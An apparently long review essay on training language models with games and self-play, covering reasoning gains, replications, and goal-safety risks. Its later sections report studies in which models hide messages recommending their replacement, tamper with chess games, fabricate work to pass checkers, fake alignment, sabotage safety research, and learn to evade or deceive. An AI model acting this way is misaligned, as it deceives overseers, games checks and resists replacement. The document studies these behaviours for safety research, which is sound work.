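The model gained about 27 points on problems about scenes of simple objects but only 3 on general mathematics. The larger gain isn't specific to games. Several other research groups had trained the same starting model on mathematics or other reasoning problems, and four of their versions scored between 76 and 83 per cent on the same scenes. The starting model was evidently close to being able to solve these problems, and several kinds of training were enough to make it able to.

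Xie and colleagues also report that their model beat MM-Eureka, a version trained on mathematics, by 28.7 points in geometry. Most of that lead comes from one of the two geometry tests, where MM-Eureka scored 3.8 per cent and the starting model 45.6. MM-Eureka probably gave its answers in a form that the test didn't accept, since training on mathematics is unlikely to have destroyed nearly all of a model's skill at geometry. On general mathematics, the two models were almost level, at 50.6 and 50.1 per cent.

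The training instructions also included hints that GPT-4o wrote, such as a suggestion to find the nearest apple by calculating distances. These hints account for little of the result, since the Snake model averaged 59.5 per cent over the first three tests without them and 62.3 with them, compared with the original 49.1.

Xie and colleagues tested the model on seven Atari games that it hadn't practised, and its total score rose from 1,253 to 2,251. Of the 998 extra points, 700 came from Ms. Pac-Man, a game that awards points by the hundred. The model improved in five games, did not improve in Pong, and fell from 9 points to 0 in Breakout.

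### Can a meaningless reward do the same?

If a model improves at mathematics after playing games, there is a strong reason to doubt that winning taught it something. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems but gave out the rewards at random. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 points from 49.4 per cent. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points, and rewarding particular wrong answers added 24.1.

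A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability. Shao and colleagues traced part of that ability to the model's habit of writing Python code while reasoning, even though it couldn't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time with code and 28 per cent without. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65 to over 90 per cent, even when the rewards were meaningless.

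The training method can strengthen such habits by accident. It limits how far an update can move the probability of each piece of text, often to within 20 per cent of the old value. Random rewards push probabilities up as often as down, so without this limit the pushes should cancel out. For a piece of text with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the method never blocks an increase. It does block further decreases once the probability falls below the lower limit of 0.72. Shao and colleagues argue that, on balance, the model does more of what it already tended to do.

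There may also be other explanations. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) links some of the gains to test answers that the models had memorised. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used data that the model is believed never to have seen. It reports that training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are.

Random rewards usually had no effect on Llama and OLMo models or made them worse, so Shao and colleagues warned against drawing conclusions from Qwen models alone. Testing other models reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because they sometimes improve with random rewards too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports 32 runs that trained an OLMo-2 model on school mathematics with random rewards. Three runs gained more than ten points, while 15 ended with scores of 5 per cent or less. In other runs, the model made large gains even when random tokens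 (word fragments) replaced the questions.

This may weaken the results from games, since most of the SPIRAL models belong to the Qwen family, although Octothinker, which gained 8 points, does not. Liu and colleagues noted in response that their model collapsed when trained against an opponent that moved at random. But that doesn't test the effect of random rewards, because good moves still beat a random opponent more often than bad ones do. A better check would be to have the model play itself as before, but decide by coin toss which side gets the reward.

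Xie and colleagues ran such a check by replacing the correct answers in Snake with random moves. The average over three tests went from 49.1 to 49.4 per cent, compared with 62.3 per cent with the correct answers. This is good evidence that the content of the game mattered. Random rewards occasionally produce a large gain, which a single run could easily miss, but because this happens only occasionally, luck is unlikely to explain the 13-point gain with correct answers.

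*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports a similar result for logic puzzles. Training on them improved a model's performance on other tasks only when the reward depended on correct answers, not when it was random or depended only on format.

### Other researchers try SPIRAL

Two other groups have since trained models with SPIRAL, and both found smaller or less consistent gains. *Stratagem* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used SPIRAL's official code and the same starting model, Qwen3-4B-Base. On AMC-23, a set of 40 competition problems, the model's score fell from 50 to 45 per cent, whereas the original paper had reported a rise from 42.4 to 61.6 per cent. The fall amounts to only two problems, so it doesn't show that SPIRAL does harm, but *Stratagem* did not reproduce the original gain of 19 points. It did confirm a large gain on another test, Minerva Math, from 24.3 to 42.3 per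 cent.

Yuan and colleagues applied SPIRAL to Qwen3-4B, which had already had ordinary training in reasoning. Its average over seven tests rose from 60.7 to 63.8 per cent, but almost all of the gain came from two of them. It solved four more problems on AMC, and its score on AQUA, a set of algebra questions, rose from 39.8 to 51.2 per cent. Its score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell by two points. Before SPIRAL, the model scored 80.7 per cent on AQUA when several copies debated the answers, so the 39.8 per cent it scored alone probably had more to do with the test conditions than with its algebra.

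On mathematics problems from the MATH collection, Qwen3-4B scored 87.6 per cent before playing games and 87.5 afterwards. The version that Liu and colleagues trained from the base model reached 78.2. The two papers may have tested the models differently, but these results suggest that ordinary training improves a model more than these games do, and that the games add little after it.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu propose that a model trained with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples in its instructions, which requires no training. Several reported gains would look smaller by this standard, because a base model's first score often reflects confusion about what the test requires.

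Feng and colleagues think SPIRAL's weakness is that it rewards every kind of winning thought equally. A player may win at poker by remembering that a king beats a queen, which is useless elsewhere, or by listing the possible cases and comparing their expected values. They had GPT-4 score a sample of the game records for abstract reasoning (*φ*, up to 1) and for reasoning that develops from turn to turn (*ψ*, from −1 to 1), and gave the other records the average scores. The adjusted reward is

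*Aφ* + 0.2*ψ*

If a win is worth 0.6, and its record scores 0.5 for abstraction and 1 for development, the adjusted reward is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2, or 0.5. The resulting model solved 24 of the 40 AMC problems, compared with 20 for the base model and 18 for SPIRAL. On AIME 2024, a harder competition with 30 problems, it solved 6 and the base model solved 3.

These numbers are too small to settle much, but the idea is reasonable. Its drawback is that the rules of poker no longer define success, and such rules were what made games attractive for training. Instead, GPT-4 is used to select which thoughts to keep, based on a standard of good reasoning learned from human writing.

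### Twenty-nine families of games

*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative study so far. It used 29 families of two-player zero-sum games, most of them written by a language model, and tested four models from three developers on 13 sets of problems in mathematics, science, logic and spatial reasoning.

Training had two stages. In the first, each model learned to imitate how the larger Qwen3-32B played the games against itself, including its written reasoning. In the second, each smaller model played against itself and learned from the results. Li and colleagues also trained copies to imitate Qwen3-32B on the same amount of text, drawn from either only the three SPIRAL games or ordinary reasoning problems.

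| Model | Before | Imitation: ordinary problems | Imitation: 3 games | Imitation: 29 families | 29 families, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Qwen3-4B-Base gained 19.4 points in total, 17 of them from imitation. Imitating the large model on ordinary problems would have added 15.3. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning how a stronger model reasons, regardless of the subject. When Li and colleagues had the small model imitate only the moves, without the reasoning, its score fell to 28.8 per cent, far below its starting score.

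Games still did slightly better than ordinary problems for three of the four models, by 1.7 to 3.3 points. This counts in favour of games, because the ordinary problems had answers that people had checked, and 43 per cent of them were competition mathematics. Qwen3-4B-Base even did better in mathematics after imitating games, at 45.7 per cent against 40.6. Li and colleagues suggest that the arithmetic in the betting and negotiation games helped. For Mistral's model, however, ordinary problems did better by 5.8 points, and the three SPIRAL games did not help.

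Self-play, the part closest to the old hopes for a seed AI, added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. Even this depended on a new way to calculate the average *b* that the method subtracts from each result. With hundreds of variants, the model plays each one only a few times, so the average for a single variant is unreliable. Li and colleagues combine it with a prediction *m* from similar games:

*b* = (*Kȳ* + *κm*) / (*K* + *κ*)

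Here *ȳ* is the average result of *K* other plays of the same game from the same side, and *κ* sets how much weight the prediction gets. In the main experiments, *κ* was 4 and *K* was usually 4, which gave the average and the prediction equal weight. For example, if the other plays average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, *b* is 0.3. With SPIRAL's method instead, self-play on the same games added 1.7 points for one model and 0.2 for another, and made the other two slightly worse.

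Variety mattered more than the amount of practice. With the same number of game records, training Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate play from 23 families of games instead of 4 raised its score from 59.1 to 63.5 per cent. With all 29 families, the score stopped rising after about 1,000 records. A seed AI would therefore probably gain more from a few games in each of many families than from millions of games of Go.

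Imitation may also work well when the large model's reasoning comes from a search. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained a model on records that ranked the possible moves in games and gave their consequences, somewhat as AlphaZero's network learns from its search. The average score on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6 per cent, but the benefit varied between models.

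### Games against mathematics and code

In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) compared training on games with training on the usual subjects, mathematics and programming. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 game tasks, another on 100 mathematics problems and a third on 100 programming problems. The games included mazes, puzzles and simplified arcade games, shown as grids of symbols. All three copies then tried the same 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection covering algebra, geometry, graphs and other subjects.

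The copy trained on games got 63.5 per cent right, against 62.3 for mathematics, 59.0 for code and 56.0 for the original model. The lead over mathematics is small but larger than chance differences between problems would explain. It could still be due to chance in training, because each kind of training was run only once.

The comparison may also have favoured games. Each game task can produce endless new levels, while the mathematics set had only 100 fixed problems, and a larger set might have taught the model more. Reasoning Gym also includes games among its subjects, though the game-trained copy led in algebra and graphs too.

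Programming is the skill that matters most to a seed AI, and there is little evidence that game play improves it. Creus Castanyer and colleagues found no clear change on SWE-bench, the set of real software faults that the Darwin Gödel Machine used, or on a set of recent mathematics competitions. Feng and colleagues' model did gain about 10 points on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, to reach 77.9 per cent. But it started as a base model and also learned from GPT-4's judgements, and solving short exercises is very different from redesigning a large program.

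Weak transfer is not unique to games. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), which examines models trained on mathematics, notes that researchers still disagree about how far reinforcement learning of any kind carries over to other subjects.

### Does it have to be a contest?

Most of these experiments can't show whether competition itself helps. The best evidence that it does comes from Liu and colleagues, who compared self-play with training against fixed opponents. A model trained only against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5 per cent, but it gained less on reasoning tests than a model trained by self-play. In self-play, the model won between 50 and 52 per cent of games against a slightly earlier version of itself, so it always had an opponent of about its own strength.

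An opponent is only one way to keep tasks at the right difficulty, though. Yuan and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B on three games and gave each the same seven tests. The copy trained on Mini Hanabi, a cooperative game in which both players share a score, gained 1.3 points, which fell between the gains from two competitive games, tic-tac-toe (2.8) and Kuhn poker (0.6). Rotation, which has no other player, worked about as well as Snake. If competition has a special benefit, it is too small to show up in comparisons like these.

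### What the models knew before they played

The proposals of the late 1990s described a program that would start with little knowledge and build its abilities through practice. The language models in these experiments had already been trained on a vast amount of human writing, including textbooks, solved problems and discussions of poker. When such a model gets better at algebra after playing cards, it may have learned something new from the games, or it may have learned to make better use of its earlier training.

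Much of the evidence favours the second explanation. The gains from self-play were largest in base models and small in models that had already had ordinary training. Training on a three-card poker game alone did nearly as well as training on three games together. The benefit of the same games also varied greatly between starting models.

None of these experiments shows broad ability arising from games alone. AlphaZero and the XLand agents learned without human text, but AlphaZero's skill was limited to one game and the XLand agents' to one kind of world. The models whose game training improved their mathematics had all learned from text first. To separate the effect of games from that of text, researchers would have to train a program on a wide variety of games without any human text, then teach it mathematics or programming. If it learned faster than an identical program that had never played,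 the difference would be due to the games.

Games may still be useful to a modern seed AI, which would almost certainly start from a language model, even if they only bring out abilities the model already has. But there is a limit to how much this can improve a model, and self-play alone has so far raised the score of a model that already reasons well by only a few points.

### Programs that invent new practice games

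Since variety seems to help, a self-improving program would need a steady supply of new games, and people can't write them fast enough. Li and colleagues used language models to write them. One model describes a game in words, and another writes the code that decides which moves are legal, what they do and who has won. A fixed template turns the result into rewards and controls what each player can see. A third model, from a different family, writes its own version from the same description. The computer plays both versions with the same random choices and rejects the game if the results differ.

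These checks are necessary because code can run without errors and still implement the wrong game. For example, a checkers program that let pieces move backwards would run, but it would reward the wrong moves. The process produced 26 new families of games, but their variety is still limited by the templates people designed, which cover only placing pieces on a grid, betting and negotiating.

Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, used a language model as a teacher for a separate learner. The learner starts with no knowledge from text and plays Craftax, a survival game in which it has to gather resources, make tools and fight its way down through a dungeon. The language model, Qwen3-235B, writes new levels in code based on what the learner can and can't do. It can change the landscape, the starting equipment or the strength of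 monsters.

The system prefers levels that the learner sometimes passes and sometimes fails. If the learner succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts, the level's score is

*p*(1 − *p*)

A level that the learner passes half the time scores 0.25, while one it passes one time in ten scores 0.09. This formula gives its highest scores to levels of middling difficulty, where the learner has both successes and failures to compare, whereas Absolute Zero gives its highest rewards to problems that the solver almost always fails.

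When the learner passes a level at least half the time but fails more than three-quarters of its attempts at every harder version, the system may request another version. In one pattern Mitsides and colleagues observed, the language model provided resources in early levels and removed them in later ones. At least a fifth of the practice is in the real game so that the learner doesn't become good only at invented levels.

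After two billion steps of practice, the learner scored 16 per cent more than one trained with the best earlier method for choosing levels. It also won some late fights that learners trained by the other methods never won. Without feedback on the learner's progress, the language model's levels did not keep it improving.

The experiment shows that a program can design useful lessons for another program, but not that the lessons produce general ability. Mitsides and colleagues tested the learner only in Craftax. The teacher also had far broader knowledge than the learner, acquired from text.

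## Does training a system to win make its goals unsafe?

Training on games changes a program's tendencies as well as its abilities. When a language model gets better at mathematics by learning to win at poker, the training also strengthens the habits that helped it win. A seed AI could pass those habits on to every later version of itself.

Training a system to win carries three separate risks. A program that receives a point whenever a file records a win may learn to pursue the point, or the record in the file, instead of good play. A program may learn from zero-sum games to treat others as opponents, even where both sides could gain. It may also win by means its makers did not intend, such as secretly moving a piece.

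These problems can occur separately. A program that moves the piece because somebody told it to win by any means doesn't necessarily value the score for its own sake, and a program that never cheats may still treat everyone as a rival. The remedies also differ. A score that the program can't edit prevents one kind of cheating but doesn't address rivalry.

### Winning as a means to something else

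*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described how a seed AI's goals should fit together for it to benefit people and not harm them. It distinguished supergoals, which the AI values for their own sake, from subgoals, which the AI values only because it expects them to lead to a supergoal. For example, opening the car door is a subgoal of driving to work.

The AI passes value down the chain according to its predictions. Suppose it predicts a future worth 23.75 if it does A and 8.94 if it doesn't. A is then worth the difference, 14.81. If an event E has an 83 per cent chance of leading to A, E is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29, and it loses that value if A loses its own.

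Yudkowsky uses chess as an illustration. Deep Blue counted pieces and assessed positions, but he notes that these have no value of their own, because in chess "the supergoal is winning". In this passage he explains how a program chooses its moves and does not discuss whether a seed AI should practise chess.

His scheme does suggest how such practice could be safe. Suppose an AI's supergoal is to help people, and it expects chess to improve its planning and better planning to make it more helpful. Winning then matters to the AI only while both predictions hold. It would also have little reason to cheat, because editing the board would not improve its planning.

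*Frontiers of Friendly AI*, an early mailing-list post, objects that the best way to play chess seems to be the same whether the player's ultimate aim is friendly or hostile. Practice would therefore make the system's subgoals more detailed but leave its supergoal as simple and brittle as it was at the start. A seed AI could become superb at chess without learning anything about what helps people.

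A more basic problem is that the scheme assumes programmers can arrange an AI's goals. In reinforcement learning, they choose only the reward, and nobody decides whether the program treats winning as a means or an end.

### Can a reward teach the intended goal?

In June 2006 Yudkowsky argued about this on the SL4 list with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In 2001 Hibbard had proposed building a superintelligence that could recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and making that happiness its reward. Yudkowsky planned to cite the proposal in a paper as an example of a mistake, because such a machine might produce tiny molecular smiley faces instead of happy people.

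Hibbard thought the example inconsistent, because a machine clever enough to rule the world would surely be able to tell a smiley face from a person. Yudkowsky agreed that it could, but said that this didn't settle whether it would classify them differently.

He gave an example in which people have labelled three human smiles as "plus" and twelve other things, mostly dogs, cats and boats, as "minus". The AI must then sort 18 new things, including two human smiles, three smiley faces and some galaxies. The labels don't determine where the smiley faces belong. They are consistent with all 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways of sorting the new things, and only the AI's way of learning makes it favour one of them.

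Yudkowsky compared this to a story, possibly a legend, about an army neural network meant to detect camouflaged tanks that learned to detect cloudy days instead. He wrote that a network the size of a planet would have failed the same way on the same photographs.

Hibbard replied that reinforcement learning is a type of problem, which many methods might solve, so the failure of one primitive network proves little. He argued that people mostly agree about what counts as a human being, and that an AI rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do. By 2004 he had replaced built-in recognition with continued learning of this kind. Yudkowsky thought this left the same problem in a new form, since the AI might now make tiny speakers that play "Yes! Good job!"

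Games have the same ambiguity. If a chess program can't edit the file that records its results, it earns the same reward in every training game whether its goal is to checkmate the opponent or to make the file record a win. The results can't show which goal the program has learned until the program can edit the file.

Later language models support part of what each man said. Because they learned from human writing, they distinguish smiley faces from people much as humans do, as Hibbard expected. But a model that knows what people mean won't necessarily act on it, and much of the recent evidence of cheating comes from models that apparently understood the task.

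### What can a board-game program affect?

A natural reply is that a board-game program's goal has nothing to do with people. AlphaZero trains only on positions, moves and results. Its network has no input that could represent a person, and its only possible actions are legal moves.

Future of Life Institute (2017) suggests playing a modern chess engine to experience a machine's goals overriding your own, and argues that the danger from advanced AI is competence rather than malice. The engine is competent, but its goal concerns only the game. The loser can switch it off at any time, and it won't resist, because no position on the board represents being switched off.

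This reply depends on what the program knows and, more importantly, on what it can do. EURISKO had no general knowledge, but because it could edit its own records, one of its heuristics gained credit for others' discoveries. Mahoney likewise pointed out that a randomly modified copy might kill its opponent instead of playing on. If the program's possible actions include a way to tamper, blind trial and error may eventually find it.

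A model with general knowledge doesn't need luck to find a way to cheat. It has learned from text about computers that the position is probably stored somewhere and that changing the stored position changes the game. It has also learned that testers exist and may be watching.

So the reply holds for AlphaZero, however well it plays, but it can't hold for long with a seed AI, which must be able to edit code and is supposed to learn about much more than chess.

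### Reasoning models that cheat

Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) took language models trained to reason step by step and told them to beat a chess engine. Some of the models tampered with the game. The experiment tested existing models rather than training them on chess, so it shows what they may do when told to win but not what practice at chess would teach them.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) considered the chess test a toy setting and built eight more varied ones. They counted an action as cheating if it scored well but was not what the developers or users intended.

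In one setting, a model has to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The checking program tests only the answer's format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and then invented a summary of an article it had never seen. In another setting, an email assistant decides which messages its user should read, and one message recommends replacing the assistant. The researchers measured how much more often a model hid this message than a similar one about replacing a different assistant.

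Every leading model they tested sometimes cheated in most settings. Grok 4 cheated the most and two Claude models the least. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Telling models not to exploit particular weaknesses, or allowing them to give up, reduced the cheating but didn't eliminate it.

The researchers also compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The rate of cheating rose by 32 to 170 per cent. On average, it roughly quadrupled in the programming settings and rose by 43 per cent in the others. Some of the increase was due to greater ability, because before the training the models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to cheat.

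The reasoning training had mostly used mathematics and programming problems, which have no opponent, so a model can learn to cheat without competing. Automatic scoring, the main attraction of games, carries this risk in other kinds of training too.

### Competing for an audience

In some contests, players win by persuading people, so the reply about board games doesn't apply. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. The models worked from real descriptions of products, candidates and news stories, 1,024 of each.

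For each one, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them while playing 20 different people. The model then learned to imitate the message the majority preferred. In a second version, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked messages about new products, candidates and stories for false or harmful content.

The table shows results for the second version. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original, minus 50 per cent.

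| Task | Model | Gain in points | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

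In one case, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material and the instructions had told the models to stay truthful. After training, both models also used more populist language in election statements and encouraged harmful behaviour more often on social media.

The trade-off is less neat than the paper's headline figures suggest. The paper pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen. The increases are also relative to low starting rates. Llama's 14 per cent rise in misrepresentation, for example, means that about three more pitches in every thousand contained it.

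Lying also did not always go with winning. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but hardly sold any better, while Llama's social media posts won more often and contained less disinformation. Training another copy of each model on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change came from competition and how much from the extra training.

Still, Llama did get better at selling. People preferred its new pitches to its old ones in 520 of 925 comparisons. The results are also awkward for Hibbard, because the reward was simulated human approval. But he wanted to reward long-term happiness, which is very different from a quick choice between two advertisements.

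### Does cheating spread to other behaviour?

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) reports that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also reasoned about harmful goals, pretended to share their trainers' aims and sabotaged safety research. Certain tricks would pass the tasks' tests without solving the problem, and the models learned about these tricks from their instructions or from specially written documents. This is more serious than a model learning to cheat only at one game, because its makers could then stop using it for that game.

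Outsiders couldn't check this directly because the models and training tasks were private. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. Cheating was easy to produce, but wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. Among the Olmo models that had learned the tricks from documents, overall misbehaviour rates ranged from 5.7 to 12.8 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat when its instructions described the tricks, but its other behaviour hardly changed.

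One test produced much higher rates. The model works as a trading assistant at a firm that will expand its AI trading programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and the model can invent a violation. The same Olmo models did so in 15 to 65 per cent of runs. They treated a colleague as an opponent, although they had learned to fool programming tests rather than to beat anyone. The 65 per cent figure comes from a small model whose overall increase was uncertain, because a copy trained without any chance to cheat also got slightly worse.

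In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating. Cheating and misbehaviour rose together during training. Models trained with instructions that said cheating was acceptable in this case also cheated, but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues, however, saw no measurable benefit from such instructions in their models.

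This suggests that misbehaviour spreads partly because the model associates cheating with being badly behaved in general. Jose and Stastny tried to break this association in advance by giving a model about 56,000 documents that described cheating as a useful way to find weaknesses in tests. The model then described cheating more favourably, but after learning to cheat it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not given the documents. A seed AI's statements about its values before training may therefore be a poor guide to how training will change those values.

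Cheating can also spread from harmless examples. Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, trained models to imitate over a thousand cases of cheating on small tasks such as writing poetry. The models went on to cheat in new ways, and some misbehaved more widely. In *Countdown-Code*, models learned to cheat when 1 per cent of the examples contained cheating, and later reinforcement learning made the cheating worse and spread it to other tasks. Since language models get much of their benefit from games by imitating records of play, a few dishonest games could do a lot of harm.

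### When the rules allow lying

Bluffing at poker is within the rules, so it might not have the same effect as rigging a test. He, Li and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*. They trained a small Qwen model on three games, including a version of Werewolf, in which some players conceal their roles. The model first imitated turns from games that stronger models had won, then learned from its own wins and losses.

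The system's win rate in these games rose from 33 to 81 per cent, and its win rate in three similar games it hadn't practised rose from 39 to 54 per cent. It learned to share information and vote with its teammates when it belonged to the majority. When it had something to hide, it told fewer outright lies but more often accused players it knew to be innocent. The other players could not easily disprove these accusations.

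He and colleagues then tested the model as an ordinary assistant in conversations where it had a reason to hide bad news. After the imitation stage, it lied outright in 47 per cent of conversations and evaded or concealed the truth in 27 per cent. After the longest training on wins and losses, these figures were 31 and 45 per cent. The share of honest answers didn't change significantly, but the game training shifted the model from outright lies towards evasion and concealment, which are harder to catch.

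### Would cooperative games be safer?

Training games need not be zero-sum, since Yuan and colleagues' cooperative card game improved a model's reasoning about as much as their competitive games did. Skill at competing also doesn't seem to determine how willing a model is to cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. The models competed in similar ways, but their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Google's newest models cooperated until the other player could no longer punish them, then always stopped.

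However, choosing a game where both players can gain is not enough. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models on three such games. In one, two players divide ten coins. In each round, a coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 point to the other. If both demand everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If they give all the coins to whoever values them more, they average 50, and over many rounds both do better. Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded each player for its own points, ended up demanding everything.

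Rewarding both players for their combined points raised the average to 49.9. But these players were easy to exploit. Against a greedy player they averaged 17.5 points, while the greedy player got 50.6. The method in *You Only Align Once* (2026) may have the same weakness, because it trains agents on examples in which a model cooperated regardless of how its opponent behaved, and gave principled reasons for doing so.

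Piche and colleagues had more success with a method called Advantage Alignment, which teaches a player to return good or bad treatment. Let *Aₜ* be how much better than average a move at time *t* turns out for the player, and *Bₜ* the same for the other player. Training strengthens the move in proportion to

*Aₜ* + *βγBₜ* Σ *γ*^(*t*−*k*) *Aₖ*

The sum covers the player's earlier moves *k*, *γ* gives recent moves more weight, and *β* sets the strength of the effect. Suppose the player loses 1 point by making a generous move, the other player gains 3, and *βγ* is 0.5. If the game has gone well so far and the sum is 1, the total is −1 + 0.5 × 3 × 1 = 0.5, so training encourages generosity. If the game has gone badly and the sum is −1, the total is −2.5, so training discourages it.

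In the coin game, players trained this way averaged 41.6 points with each other. Against a greedy player, they scored 26.2 to their opponent's 30.0, so they were much harder to exploit. They still took some advantage of players who always cooperated, scoring 44.9 to their partners' 37.1. The training was also unreliable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with an Olmo model broke down and produced malformed output.
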